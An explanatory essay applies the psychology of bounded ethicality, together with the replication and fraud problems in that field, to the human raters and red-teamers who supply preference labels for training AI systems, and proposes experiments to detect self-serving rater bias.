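# Bounded ethicality and the people who give AI systems human feedback

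## Bounded ethicality and how human feedback is collected

Bounded ethicality is a term from psychology for systematic limits on ethical judgement. These limits lead people to act against standards they would endorse on reflection, often without noticing. The term belongs to behavioural ethics, which studies what people actually do when they face a moral choice. Researchers in the field have mostly studied students, managers and professionals such as auditors.

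Companies that build AI systems ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind those people preferred. These people, called raters, may be paid contractors, experts or ordinary users. Companies also use red-teamers, who try to make a system behave badly to find its faults before others do. If ordinary people have predictable blind spots about their own conduct, raters and red-teamers presumably share them, and a model trained on their judgements could pick up the effects.

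Whether that happens is largely unknown, because few researchers have looked for bounded ethicality in raters. There is little direct evidence, meaning results from people who rate or attack AI outputs. Most of the case rests on transferred evidence, meaning results from people who do other tasks, such as auditors, which apply to raters only by analogy. Some predictions are untested inferences that neither kind of evidence supports.

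### Where the idea comes from

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people do not reason like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory, because they have limited information, time and ability to calculate. He called this bounded rationality. From the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people rely on mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work well but can cause predictable mistakes.

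That predictability matters a good deal for AI training because averaging the labels of many raters reduces only random errors, which have no common direction. If an error pushes many raters the same way, adding raters does not remove it. Raters' errors would tend to be shared in this way if they have the blind spots that behavioural ethics describes and work under similar pressures.

Simon noticed an ethical side to his own idea. In 1983 he wrote that people who give a large part of their lives to an activity come to value it more than they did before. He thought most bias of this kind was not dishonesty, "which perhaps makes it more insidious than if it were." *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2005 book chapter by Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji, starts from that remark. It defines bounded ethicality as "the limits on the quality of decision-making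 with ethical import" and adds a motive to Simon's account. People who misjudge a probability are usually just saving effort, but people who misjudge an ethical question often have a self-image to protect as well.

Chugh and colleagues propose that people hold a stubborn view of themselves as moral, competent and deserving. Because they feel moral, they expect to resist the temptation of an unfair gain; because they feel competent, they expect to do the job properly; and because they feel deserving, they see any advantage as earned. A person would need these qualities to be immune to a conflict of interest, so people who believe they have them conclude that the conflict is not a problem and stop looking for its effects. This leaves them more exposed to it than someone with a humbler self-image would be. People overlook the problem in their own case, but Chugh and colleagues do not dispute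 that they can recognise conflicts of interest in the abstract or in others.

Some of these conflicts are visible. When an accounting firm audits a client and also sells it consulting, the auditor knows about the conflict and vows to stay unbiased. Others hardly look like conflicts, because they feel like loyalty to a team, a nation or a profession. Chugh and colleagues cite a study which found that social scientists had 41% greater odds of citing someone whose surname fell in the same ethnic category (Jewish or non-Jewish) as their own. The pattern held even among researchers who studied prejudice.

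The chapter also discusses what psychologists call the illusion of objectivity. In five studies that Armor reported in 1998, about 85% of participants believed they were more objective than their average peer. This figure alone does not prove that anyone was wrong, because 85% of a group can be more objective than the group's mean if a few members are much less objective. Stronger evidence is that participants kept their belief after learning about the illusion. Similarly, in an experiment by Babcock and Loewenstein, people who had been taught about self-serving bias lowered their expectations of everyone else's objectivity but did not change their rating of their own.

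Other experiments in the chapter also show the bias. Kronzon and Darley showed participants a video of a negotiation in which one side deceived the other. Viewers randomly allied with the victim judged the deception more harshly than neutral viewers or those allied with the deceiver. Because the sides were assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to the assignment. Diekmann and colleagues had business students divide resources between two divisions of a company and then judge the fairness of the split. Students who benefited from the split found it appropriate even when it gave them more than they had earlier called fair, and the effect was stronger when information about who deserved what was vague.

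All of this evidence comes from research in other settings, done years before anyone trained a chatbot. The finding about vagueness probably applies best to raters. People maintain inflated self-assessments when nobody can check them, and a rater deciding which of two answers is kinder or more helpful has very few facts to check that judgment against.

Professional pride offers less protection than professionals tend to think. In 2000, Joseph Berardino of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that auditors' professionalism and objectivity solved the independence problem. The commissioners appeared to be persuaded. Chugh and colleagues say the resulting lack of auditor independence contributed to many corporate failures.

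Chugh, who co-wrote the chapter, later revised the idea with Kern in *A dynamic and cyclical model of bounded ethicality* (2016). They argued that the original model had described the phenomenon better than the psychology behind it. They redefined bounded ethicality as the ordinary processes by which people enhance and protect their ethical self-view, and they allowed that these processes can produce good conduct as well as bad. The newer definition may well be more accurate, but it is harder to refute because it fits results in both directions. The older definition is more useful for predicting what raters will do. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel keep it in *On Behavioral Ethics*, where bounded ethicality applies when people's decisions harm others in a way that conflicts with their own conscious beliefs and preferences.

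Researchers have named particular forms of the problem. Motivated blindness is failing to notice a wrong or a fault when noticing it would be against the observer's interests. In ethical fading, a person loses sight of the moral side of a decision and treats it as a business, technical or procedural matter. Moral licensing is behaving less morally after behaving morally, though how well this effect replicates is disputed.

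### How a judgement becomes a score

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on current practice, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots in February 2025, and asks which is better. The example illustrates a question with no right answer. Engineers can produce labels without a human when a computer can check the answer, such as the solution to a maths problem or whether a reply obeyed an instruction to use only lower-case letters. They turn to people for qualities no program can verify, such as clarity or kindness, and ask for comparisons because judging two answers is far easier than writing a good one.

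In the basic task, a rater reads a request and two responses and marks which response is better. The record of that judgment is called a preference label. The details vary. In Anthropic's early research, raters read a whole conversation and then placed their preference on an eight-point scale with no middle option. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets visitors declare a tie. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers side by side. Many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

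These choices affect the data. A rater who finds two answers equally good but cannot register a tie must still pick one. The choice may then depend on length, tone, agreement with the rater's own opinion or a wish to finish. A small self-serving motive probably has most of its effect in these near-ties, where neither answer is obviously better. This inference is untested, but it follows naturally from the finding that self-serving judgement increases with vagueness.

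Engineers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. They usually start by reducing each comparison to a chosen response and a rejected one, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. The reward model scores both responses, and training adjusts it until the gap between the two scores matches how likely a rater would be to prefer the first response to the second. The training data contain only comparisons, not a value for any single response. The trained reward model then scores new responses from the AI system, far more than people could read, and engineers train the system further to produce responses that score well.

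As Lambert points out, that one number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the influence of the interface. If a rater preferred an answer for a bad reason, that reason also affects the number. The label doesn't record why the rater made the choice.

Users who vote on answers in a chatbot or on a public site are untrained volunteers. Their votes have become valuable. In 2026 Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching a testing service for businesses. AI developers commonly hire paid raters through outside vendors. Lambert, who commissioned such data while working at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, puts a typical contract at around $500,000. The data arrives in batches, and the buyer discards much of the early ones while both sides work out what they want.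 Vendors can't meet all the demand, and they favour well-known customers with big budgets.

Buyer and vendor also agree on detailed instructions for each task, which outsiders don't normally see. OpenAI was an early exception. In 2022 it published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which include pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. OpenAI later deleted the document, and Lambert recovered a copy.

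A buyer or vendor can check the work by slipping in check items, which are tasks with a known answer, or by giving several raters the same task and comparing their answers. The goldfish poems can't serve as check items because they have no agreed answer, and comparing answers won't reveal an error that all the raters share.

The terms of the raters' employment are harder to establish. Lambert calls the collection of this data the most opaque part of post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Very few open models come with both their human preference data and an account of how the developers gathered it, and contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. This secrecy makes it hard to apply behavioural ethics to raters, because their pay and the checks on their work determine what they stand to lose by reporting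 a fault, and outsiders can rarely find out about either. Lambert's other open questions include whether paid raters' labels hold for the people who use the product, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

Raters judge answers that the system has already given, while red-teamers write requests designed to draw out bad answers, such as instructions for a weapon or a cruel remark to someone in distress, and record which requests work. Developers can use the successful requests to train the system to refuse or to test the next version. Research on moral licensing may apply to red-teamers because their work requires them to deliberately do things they would normally avoid, for a good purpose.

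### The field's own record

Anyone who applies behavioural ethics to raters has to consider that some of the field's most famous results are no longer credible, a few because they failed to replicate and others because the data were fabricated.

The "signing at the top" study is an example of both. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In the first experiment, 101 people solved maths puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A second laboratory experiment and a field study of about 13,000 car-insurance customers had similar results. Governments around the world put time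 and effort into using the idea.

In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a team that included all five original authors, ran six new studies with 5,794 participants and found no effect of signing first. One of the six was a direct replication of the first experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. They also re-examined the insurance data and saw that the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which should not happen with random assignment.

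In 2021 the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the paper that September, according to a note by Mazar on Many Co-Authors, a site where co-authors post information about papers they wrote with Gino. Two years later the bloggers argued in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) that the first experiment's data were also false and that a different person was responsible. Eight rows in the spreadsheet were duplicated or out of order, and all eight were among the results that most strongly favoured the hypothesis. Excel's hidden record of the order of its calculations indicated that someone had moved rows by hand from one experimental group to another. Ariely had supervised the insurance study, but the bloggers wrote that they did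 not know for sure who had fabricated its data. They wrote that Gino was the only author who had handled the data for the first experiment.

Data Colada had by then reported four of Gino's papers to Harvard Business School, where she was a professor. An internal investigation found her responsible for research misconduct and recommended her dismissal, according to Isaac in The Harvard Crimson. Journals retracted all four papers, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations. Her lawyers have argued in court that Harvard never proved she committed misconduct and that its investigators made her prove her innocence, according to Ethier's *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question* (2026).

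On 2 November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in Francesca Gino's lawsuit, but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim, for breach of contract. The court has entered no final judgment, and Harvard's counterclaim for defamation is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Joe, Leif and Uri (2026, *Data Falsificada #5*) have alleged fraud in a fifth paper, on leadership, which Gino wrote with two colleagues in 2011.

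The Ten Commandments study failed in a more ordinary way, in that its result did not replicate. In 2008 Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task, claiming about one and a half fewer solved puzzles than people who had recalled ten books from their schooldays. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered replication report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, pooled 19 replications with 4,674 participants, all following a plan fixed in advance. People who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more solved puzzles than the others, a difference in the opposite direction from the original result and too small to distinguish from zero.

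Another of Ariely's papers, an influential 2002 study of deadlines, was retracted in September 2026 after Data Colada found signs of tampering in its data (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Ariely accepted that the data could not be trusted and said he was not sure how it had happened.

The signing and Ten Commandments studies both suggested that people behave better when reminded of their morals at the right moment. The failure of that remedy leaves open whether the underlying problem exists, but it should make anyone wary of adding an honesty pledge to a rating task and expecting cleaner labels. The experiments behind the 2005 chapter predate the disputed papers on dishonesty, and neither Gino nor Ariely ran the ones described above. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not replace large replications like the one that failed to reproduce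 the Ten Commandments result. The later literature also includes papers that Gino co-authored, among them work that Chugh and Kern cite on how people overlook misconduct when it worsens gradually. Other laboratories need to confirm those findings before they can carry much weight.

The evidence for ordinary, small-scale cheating has held up better. Kristal and colleagues found no benefit from signing first, but they repeatedly found cheating. In one of their studies, people rolled a twelve-sided die twice in private and reported the total in exchange for lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged 13. The actual averages were between 14 and 15, both in the groups that signed first and in those that did not. That is about a seventh of the way from full honesty to everyone claiming the maximum of 24. In the studies that could detect individual cheats, between 23% and 56% of people in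 the comparison groups cheated.

Yet a person who rolls a nine and reports an eleven knows what the die showed. In *Behavioral Ethics*, Bazerman and Gino (2012) distinguish wrongdoing that people recognise as wrong from wrongdoing they commit without realising it, and they reserve the term bounded ethicality for the second. This distinction is a definition, so it does not depend on anyone's data. Private die rolls are good evidence that some raters will cut corners when nobody can check, but they are no evidence that a rater can favour the wrong answer and sincerely believe the choice was fair. Support for that claim still comes mainly from the older experiments on self-serving judgement.

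## Telling an ethical blind spot from carelessness, unstable opinion, disagreement and cheating

The case that bounded ethicality distorts AI training rests on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. Raters make judgements with moral content.
2. Raters have an interest or a self-image at stake in those judgements.
3. The stake bends their judgements in a common direction.
4. The steps between the label and the trained model do not remove the result.

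The first premise holds for some tasks and not for others. Scoring how harmful a request is depends almost entirely on moral judgement, which hardly matters when comparing two poems about goldfish. We lack a count of how much rating work is mostly moral judgement, and one is hard to get because the contracts are secret.

The second requires details about pay and quality checks, which vendors rarely disclose. Users who rate replies about their own lives are an easier case, because their self-image is plainly involved.

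The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Supporting it requires experiments that change what a rater stands to gain, keep the answers the same, and find that the labels change. The labels must also shift in the same direction for many raters, though the raters need not influence one another. Most of the support so far is evidence from other settings, such as studies of auditors.

The fourth premise is about engineering. Comparing raters cannot reveal an error they all share, but the premise also needs evidence that check items and later filtering miss the error and that the reward model then learns it.

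### What a label has to depart from

To say that a stake bends a judgement implies that there was a straight one. With a maths problem that is the correct answer. With kindness or harm it depends on what the developer wanted from the rater in the first place, and developers rarely spell this out. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three possibilities. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a model on preference labels.)

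In the extension model, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves. The right label is the one the designers would have given, so designers who disagree with a rater have no reason not to overrule the rater. In the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks, so overruling them loses that information. In the authority model, raters' judgments count because of who the raters are. A random or representative group of them acts as a "mini-legislature", whose decision gives the designers a reason to act even when no answer is correct.

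Coyne finds all three models in published work. OpenAI's InstructGPT project followed the extension model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also counted it against applicants, without automatically rejecting them, if they agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early research was closer to the evidence model. The researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement, but they also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which mixed the company's opinions into the raters'. The authority model appears in a method called jury learning, where whoever runs the system decides which groups of raters settle a question and in what proportions.

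Suppose a guideline tells raters to prefer answers that refuse to discuss drug doses. One rater, a former nurse, thinks such refusals are dangerous but follows the guideline. Her label is correct in the extension model. In the evidence model, the same label, chosen for the same reasons, is a distortion, because the developer wanted to learn what a nurse thinks and the label only repeats the guideline.

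A rater may have no way of knowing whose standard to apply. InstructGPT's instructions told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, their own understanding of the words, or the community's. This ambiguity alone may explain some of the disagreement among raters.

The choice of model for the raters' role also limits what a quality check can detect. Check items with the designers' answers suit the extension model, in which raters try to copy the designers. Agreement between raters is a reasonable test under that model, or when raters are reporting the same fact, but it makes little sense when they are supposed to represent a public that disagrees.

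The standard in bounded ethicality is what the rater would endorse on reflection. A rater can therefore fall short of their own standards and still give a label that pleases the designers, or follow their conscience and give one the designers discard. It is more useful to compare the label with the one that the same rater, or a similar rater, would give with nothing at stake. This comparison works under all three models, because under none of them should a label depend on what the rater stands to gain.

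### Other reasons for the same label

Imagine a woman tells a chatbot she moved her father into a care home in the spring and has not visited him since. She asks whether she has done anything wrong. In one answer, the chatbot tells her that he is probably lonely and that she should go. In the other, it tells her that she has done enough and should look after herself. Raters who prefer an answer that criticises the user must explain why in writing on the rating form, and the vendor does not pay them for that time. A rater marks the reassuring answer as better.

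This could be an ethical blind spot. The rater would have preferred the critical answer if there had been no explanation to write. But the prospect of unpaid work made the other answer's merits easier to see, and the rater now sincerely thinks that answer is better.

There are many other possible explanations. The rater may have been in a hurry and picked the shorter answer, or may have had no opinion and clicked because the form required a choice. The rater may have formed an opinion on the spot because the woman sounded tired, and would have formed the opposite one if her message had dwelt on her father. Some people believe, after long thought, that adults do not owe their parents visits. Others take "helpful" to mean comforting. A rater who has spent the morning reading messages from people in despair may want somebody to be kind. A rater may also cheat by choosing the other answer, despite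 thinking the critical one is better, to avoid writing the explanation.

### What repeated ratings can show

A single label can't separate these explanations, but several labels from the same person can rule some of them out. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply ideas from survey research to rating data. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes because no stable opinion lies behind them. A constructed preference has a little more substance, because the person forms it on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. That is why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

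Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same rater had scored very similar material twice. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the request, the answer and the model were identical each time. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures such as apparent misreading, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. I would not rely on those proportions, because they describe only cases already known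 to be inconsistent and because the content helped decide the class. A greeting, for example, was treated as something nobody could have a stable opinion about.

In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful various requests were. The requests included three pairs in which the second request reworded the first, and about one in six ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

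Averaging would shrink random noise, but this inconsistency went along with lower harm scores. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of removing those raters, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about half the gap between them. Some of the gap could also come from the limits of the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, this is direct evidence that labels can lean one way for reasons unrelated to a rater's interests.

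Haste is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between raters. But passing an attention check shows only that a rater was paying attention at that moment. It is also unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

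The more important gap here is that consistency tests miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, and presumably miss an ethical blind spot for the same reason. A rater who is put off by unpaid writing on Monday will still be put off by it on Friday, so they would give the care-home answers the same label both times and seem to have a genuine preference. A buyer who filtered for consistency would keep this rater and might drop an honest one who was torn between the answers. This inference is untested, but if it is right, the filter could concentrate the error it was supposed to remove.

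Changing the stake is a better test. The vendor could pay for the explanation, or require one whichever answer the rater chose. A rater with a settled view about what children owe their parents should then give the same label as before, while one with a blind spot should shift towards the critical answer. A rater who is cheating should also shift, so awareness has to be considered separately.

Raters with no firm opinion might also shift, since a small incentive could tip a near-tie. Their individual labels would look erratic while the average leaned in one direction. This overlap between unstable opinion and an ethical blind spot is probably real and not a flaw in the test.

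### Strain from the work

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a different source of shared error: the rater's state, meaning their mood, attention and self-control while working. They suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off any advice. Such a rater would favour the reassuring answer to the woman whose father is in care, without gaining anything from it.

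Strain could affect preference labels if vendors move people between preference tasks and safety work, where they read violent or abusive material, or if the preference tasks themselves contain conversations about suicide and abuse.

If a fraction *f* of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by *δ*, the overall probability rises by *f* × *δ*. With a fifth of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the comforting answer gains three points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels does not shrink this shift, even if every rater works independently. Shared teams and schedules can also make labels similar, so each one adds less information. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes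 the shift harder to measure but does not increase it. All these figures are hypothetical.

So far the idea is only a proposal with an audit plan. The evidence for it is drawn from other groups, mostly content moderators, whose work has been documented to involve psychological strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, and the one that bears most directly on raters is that their preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that only companies and their vendors hold. Outsiders can more easily test predictions about finished models, such as the prediction that an affected model is especially comforting in conversations about distress but ordinary on neutral questions. But a company might have designed its model to behave that way, so finding the pattern would be weak evidence about raters.

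Labels that stay stable over time, after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes, would count against the hypothesis. So would raters who do not drift during a session. The same records could help separate strain, which should vary with the hours worked and the material read, from a blind spot, which should vary with what the rater stands to gain or lose.

### Failing to see, or preferring not to know

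The remaining two raters both chose the reassuring answer because of the unpaid explanation, and only one of them believes it is the better answer. Penalties and check items may deter the other rater, but they can do little about a fault that the first does not see.

Many behavioural ethicists think sincere error is common. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) makes a similar case about negotiators who behave unethically without intending to. Moore and Loewenstein suggest that people find it hard to see how self-interest influences their judgement because it acts automatically and often unconsciously, while working out a professional duty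 takes thought.

Von Kriegstein's *The Radical Behavioral Challenge and Wide-Scope Obligations in Business* describes the most telling evidence on this side, an auditing study. Participants, some of them professional accountants, interpreted the same company information differently depending on whether they were acting as the buyer's or the seller's auditor, even when they had strong incentives to be objective. Someone who knew the objective answer would have had good reason to give it. Von Kriegstein also warns that many findings in the field are "hotly disputed", and that one cannot tell from a biased outcome, such as a discriminatory hiring decision, whether the bias was conscious.

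Other experiments suggest that people notice enough of the wrong to want an excuse. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides what both receive. Participants were less generous when they could leave the link between their choice and the outcome uncertain. In one version they could click to learn how their choice would affect the other player, and many did not. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment.

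The finding also holds across a large literature. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people received the information. Vu and colleagues read this as consistent with people seeking excuses that protect their self-image. A person who avoids information for that reason presumably suspects what it contains.

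Part of the dispute is about what self-deception means. On the strict definition, a person holds two contradictory beliefs at once, is unaware of doing so, and has a motive for it. In the review *Always the hero to ourselves*, a different Moore (2016) concedes that most psychological research instead shows people directing their attention, reinterpreting what they did or remembering it selectively. In one study, participants waited 60% longer for a test strip to change colour when they believed a change meant good health than when they believed it meant disease. The review also cites work on people forgetting moral rules after they cheat, but Gino co-wrote those papers.

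Moore describes a business student who wrote that he would never steal and then, in the next paragraph, that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. When challenged, he insisted that this was not theft, because the company was greedy. He knew what he had done but did not see it as wrong. A rater could similarly know that the reassuring answer ignores the father but be convinced that this hardly matters. Another might correctly see the two answers as nearly equal and miss only that the unpaid explanation had decided the choice. Asking whether raters are "aware" does not distinguish these cases.

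An experiment in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) makes a clean division even harder. More than 9,000 participants acted as advisers, each recommending one of two products to a client. Product A had a known chance of paying out. Product B was equally likely to be better or worse than A. Each adviser saw one ball drawn from B as a clue to its quality and learned which product would earn them a 15-cent commission. A losing ball lowered the chance that B was better from one in two to one in four, so an adviser with a commission on B then had to choose between the commission and the client's interests.

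Some people seem to arrange the conditions for deceiving themselves, and the self-deception still works. Advisers always saw both their commission and a clue about quality before they made a recommendation, but some could choose the order. When the choice carried a cost, 41% paid to see their commission first and 30% paid to see the clue first. Among advisers whose clue conflicted with their commission and who got the order they wanted, those who had asked for the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them. The gap disappeared when advisers did not get their preferred order. Their stated beliefs also shifted. After a clue that went against their commission, they judged product B's quality more as if they had seen no clue.

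None of these awareness experiments used raters, but they suggest ways to test raters. A developer could ask them directly whether either answer neglects anyone's interests. In a 1999 study by Bersoff that Moore describes, people were less likely to keep an accidental overpayment if the experimenter asked whether the amount was right. A rater who already knew about a fault would have to lie outright to hide it. But the question might also make a sincere rater notice the fault for the first time, so a changed label wouldn't show whether the rater had known about it before.

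Avoidance is more informative. The developer could put the rest of the woman's conversation behind a link that is free to open, and see whether raters open it less often when they might have to write an explanation because of what they read. If they do, they probably suspect what is there. The test needs a comparison group that has no explanation to write, because hurried raters also skip links.

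Another test varies when raters learn about their stake. Some would learn about it before they read the answers and others only afterwards, but all would know before they chose. A deliberate cheat has no reason to choose differently depending on the order. If raters who learn late choose the critical answer more often, the stake must have affected how the others read the answers.

A developer could also pay raters to predict which answer a panel with nothing at stake preferred. If the panel preferred the critical answer, a rater who predicts this but labels the reassuring answer as better probably saw the problem. A rater who labels the reassuring answer as better and also predicts that the panel preferred it was more likely sincere. The test is not conclusive, because a rater can predict the panel's preference correctly and honestly disagree with it. To rule that out, the developer would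 have to remove the unpaid explanation and check whether the disagreement goes away.

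## Motivated blindness: raters who gain from not noticing a fault

A missed fault counts as motivated blindness only if the observer would have noticed it with nothing at stake. Someone who notices the fault but keeps quiet is cheating, and someone who would have missed it anyway has made a mistake.

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011), in *Ethical Breakdowns*, apply motivated blindness to the agencies that gave top credit ratings to poor mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were paid by the companies they rated, and the agency with the laxest standards had the best chance of winning new clients. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel think this conflict of interest helped blind the agencies to what they were doing. The case can't prove it, because an analyst who knew the securities were bad had the same reason to approve them. Experiments that pay people to be right, and measure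 whether they still lean towards their own side, come closer to proving it.

The original research is mostly about people who overlook someone else's misconduct. A rater instead overlooks a fault in a model's answer, such as an invented reference or, in the care-home example, the omission of the father. Users who rate advice about their own behaviour may have to notice that they themselves were in the wrong.

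### Why self-interest gets a head start

Moore and Loewenstein (2004) claim in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that self-interest acts faster than professional duty. They base this claim on a common distinction in psychology between automatic and controlled thinking. Automatic thinking is fast and effortless, and people can't observe it in themselves. Controlled thinking is slow and takes effort, but people can usually describe it afterwards.

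The order matters because the first reaction affects the reasoning that follows. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described people as asking "Can I believe it?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe it?" about unwelcome evidence, which they examine more strictly. Suppose a rater reads an answer with six references and would lose ten minutes looking them up. The references look real, so the rater can believe in them. By the time the rater remembers the duty to check, checking already seems unnecessary.

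Controlled thinking can correct the first reaction, but only if the person has attention to spare. In one experiment that Moore and Loewenstein describe, people memorising a seven-digit number were much more likely to choose cake over fruit salad than people memorising two digits. In another, a crime suspect's Hispanic name affected judgements of his guilt only when participants had a second task. Neither experiment involved a professional duty, so both support the general point about attention better than the claim about conflicts of interest. If that claim is right, raters are badly placed to correct their first reactions, because they read long answers quickly and repeat the task many times, and repetition tends to make a deliberate task automatic.

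It also matters whether people know who will be harmed. An auditor who is about to criticise a client's accounts knows whom the report will hurt, but doesn't know the investors it would protect. Similarly, a rater knows how a careful check will affect the day's earnings, but never meets the users who will get the bad answers.

In their 2006 paper on auditors, Moore and colleagues describe how the problem could grow over time, a process they call moral seduction. In the first year, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor overlooks it, partly because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violation together. They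 offer this sequence as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

Moral seduction might begin for a rater with one plausible statistic that the rater doesn't look up. The next week a similar statistic appears, and rejecting it would mean admitting that the earlier label was careless. This inference is untested, and the analogy with auditors is imperfect because an auditor signs the same client's accounts year after year, while a rater usually moves on to an unrelated conversation and may never see the old label again. Moral seduction should therefore be weaker in ordinary comparison work than in long projects where a rater keeps judging the same model against the same guidelines.

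Moore and colleagues also doubt that accountability helps by itself. Auditors already answer to clients and superiors, and they know what both would like to hear. People who know this tend to gradually adopt the expected view and find reasons for it, without necessarily meaning to. A rater who knows a reviewer's preferences is in much the same position.

### Auditors and forensic experts

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people can stop taking a client's side when they have reason to be objective. The first used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor.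 Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

The gap is modest and the statistical evidence for it is not strong (p = .037). But a line of text about an imaginary employer produced it, and years of experience made no difference. The participants had good reason to be careful, because the consent form's title mentioned auditor bias and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

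Raters judge what someone else has written, and earlier research suggested that people accept a biased proposal more readily than they would make one. The experiment tested this by having some auditors work out their own figures before seeing the company's, and these auditors were no less biased than the others. Asking raters to write their own answer first may therefore do little to reduce this kind of error, although one null result from auditors is weak evidence.

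The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value that their clients never saw. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' figure was $14 million. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, so both averages fell outside the range that earned the bonus.

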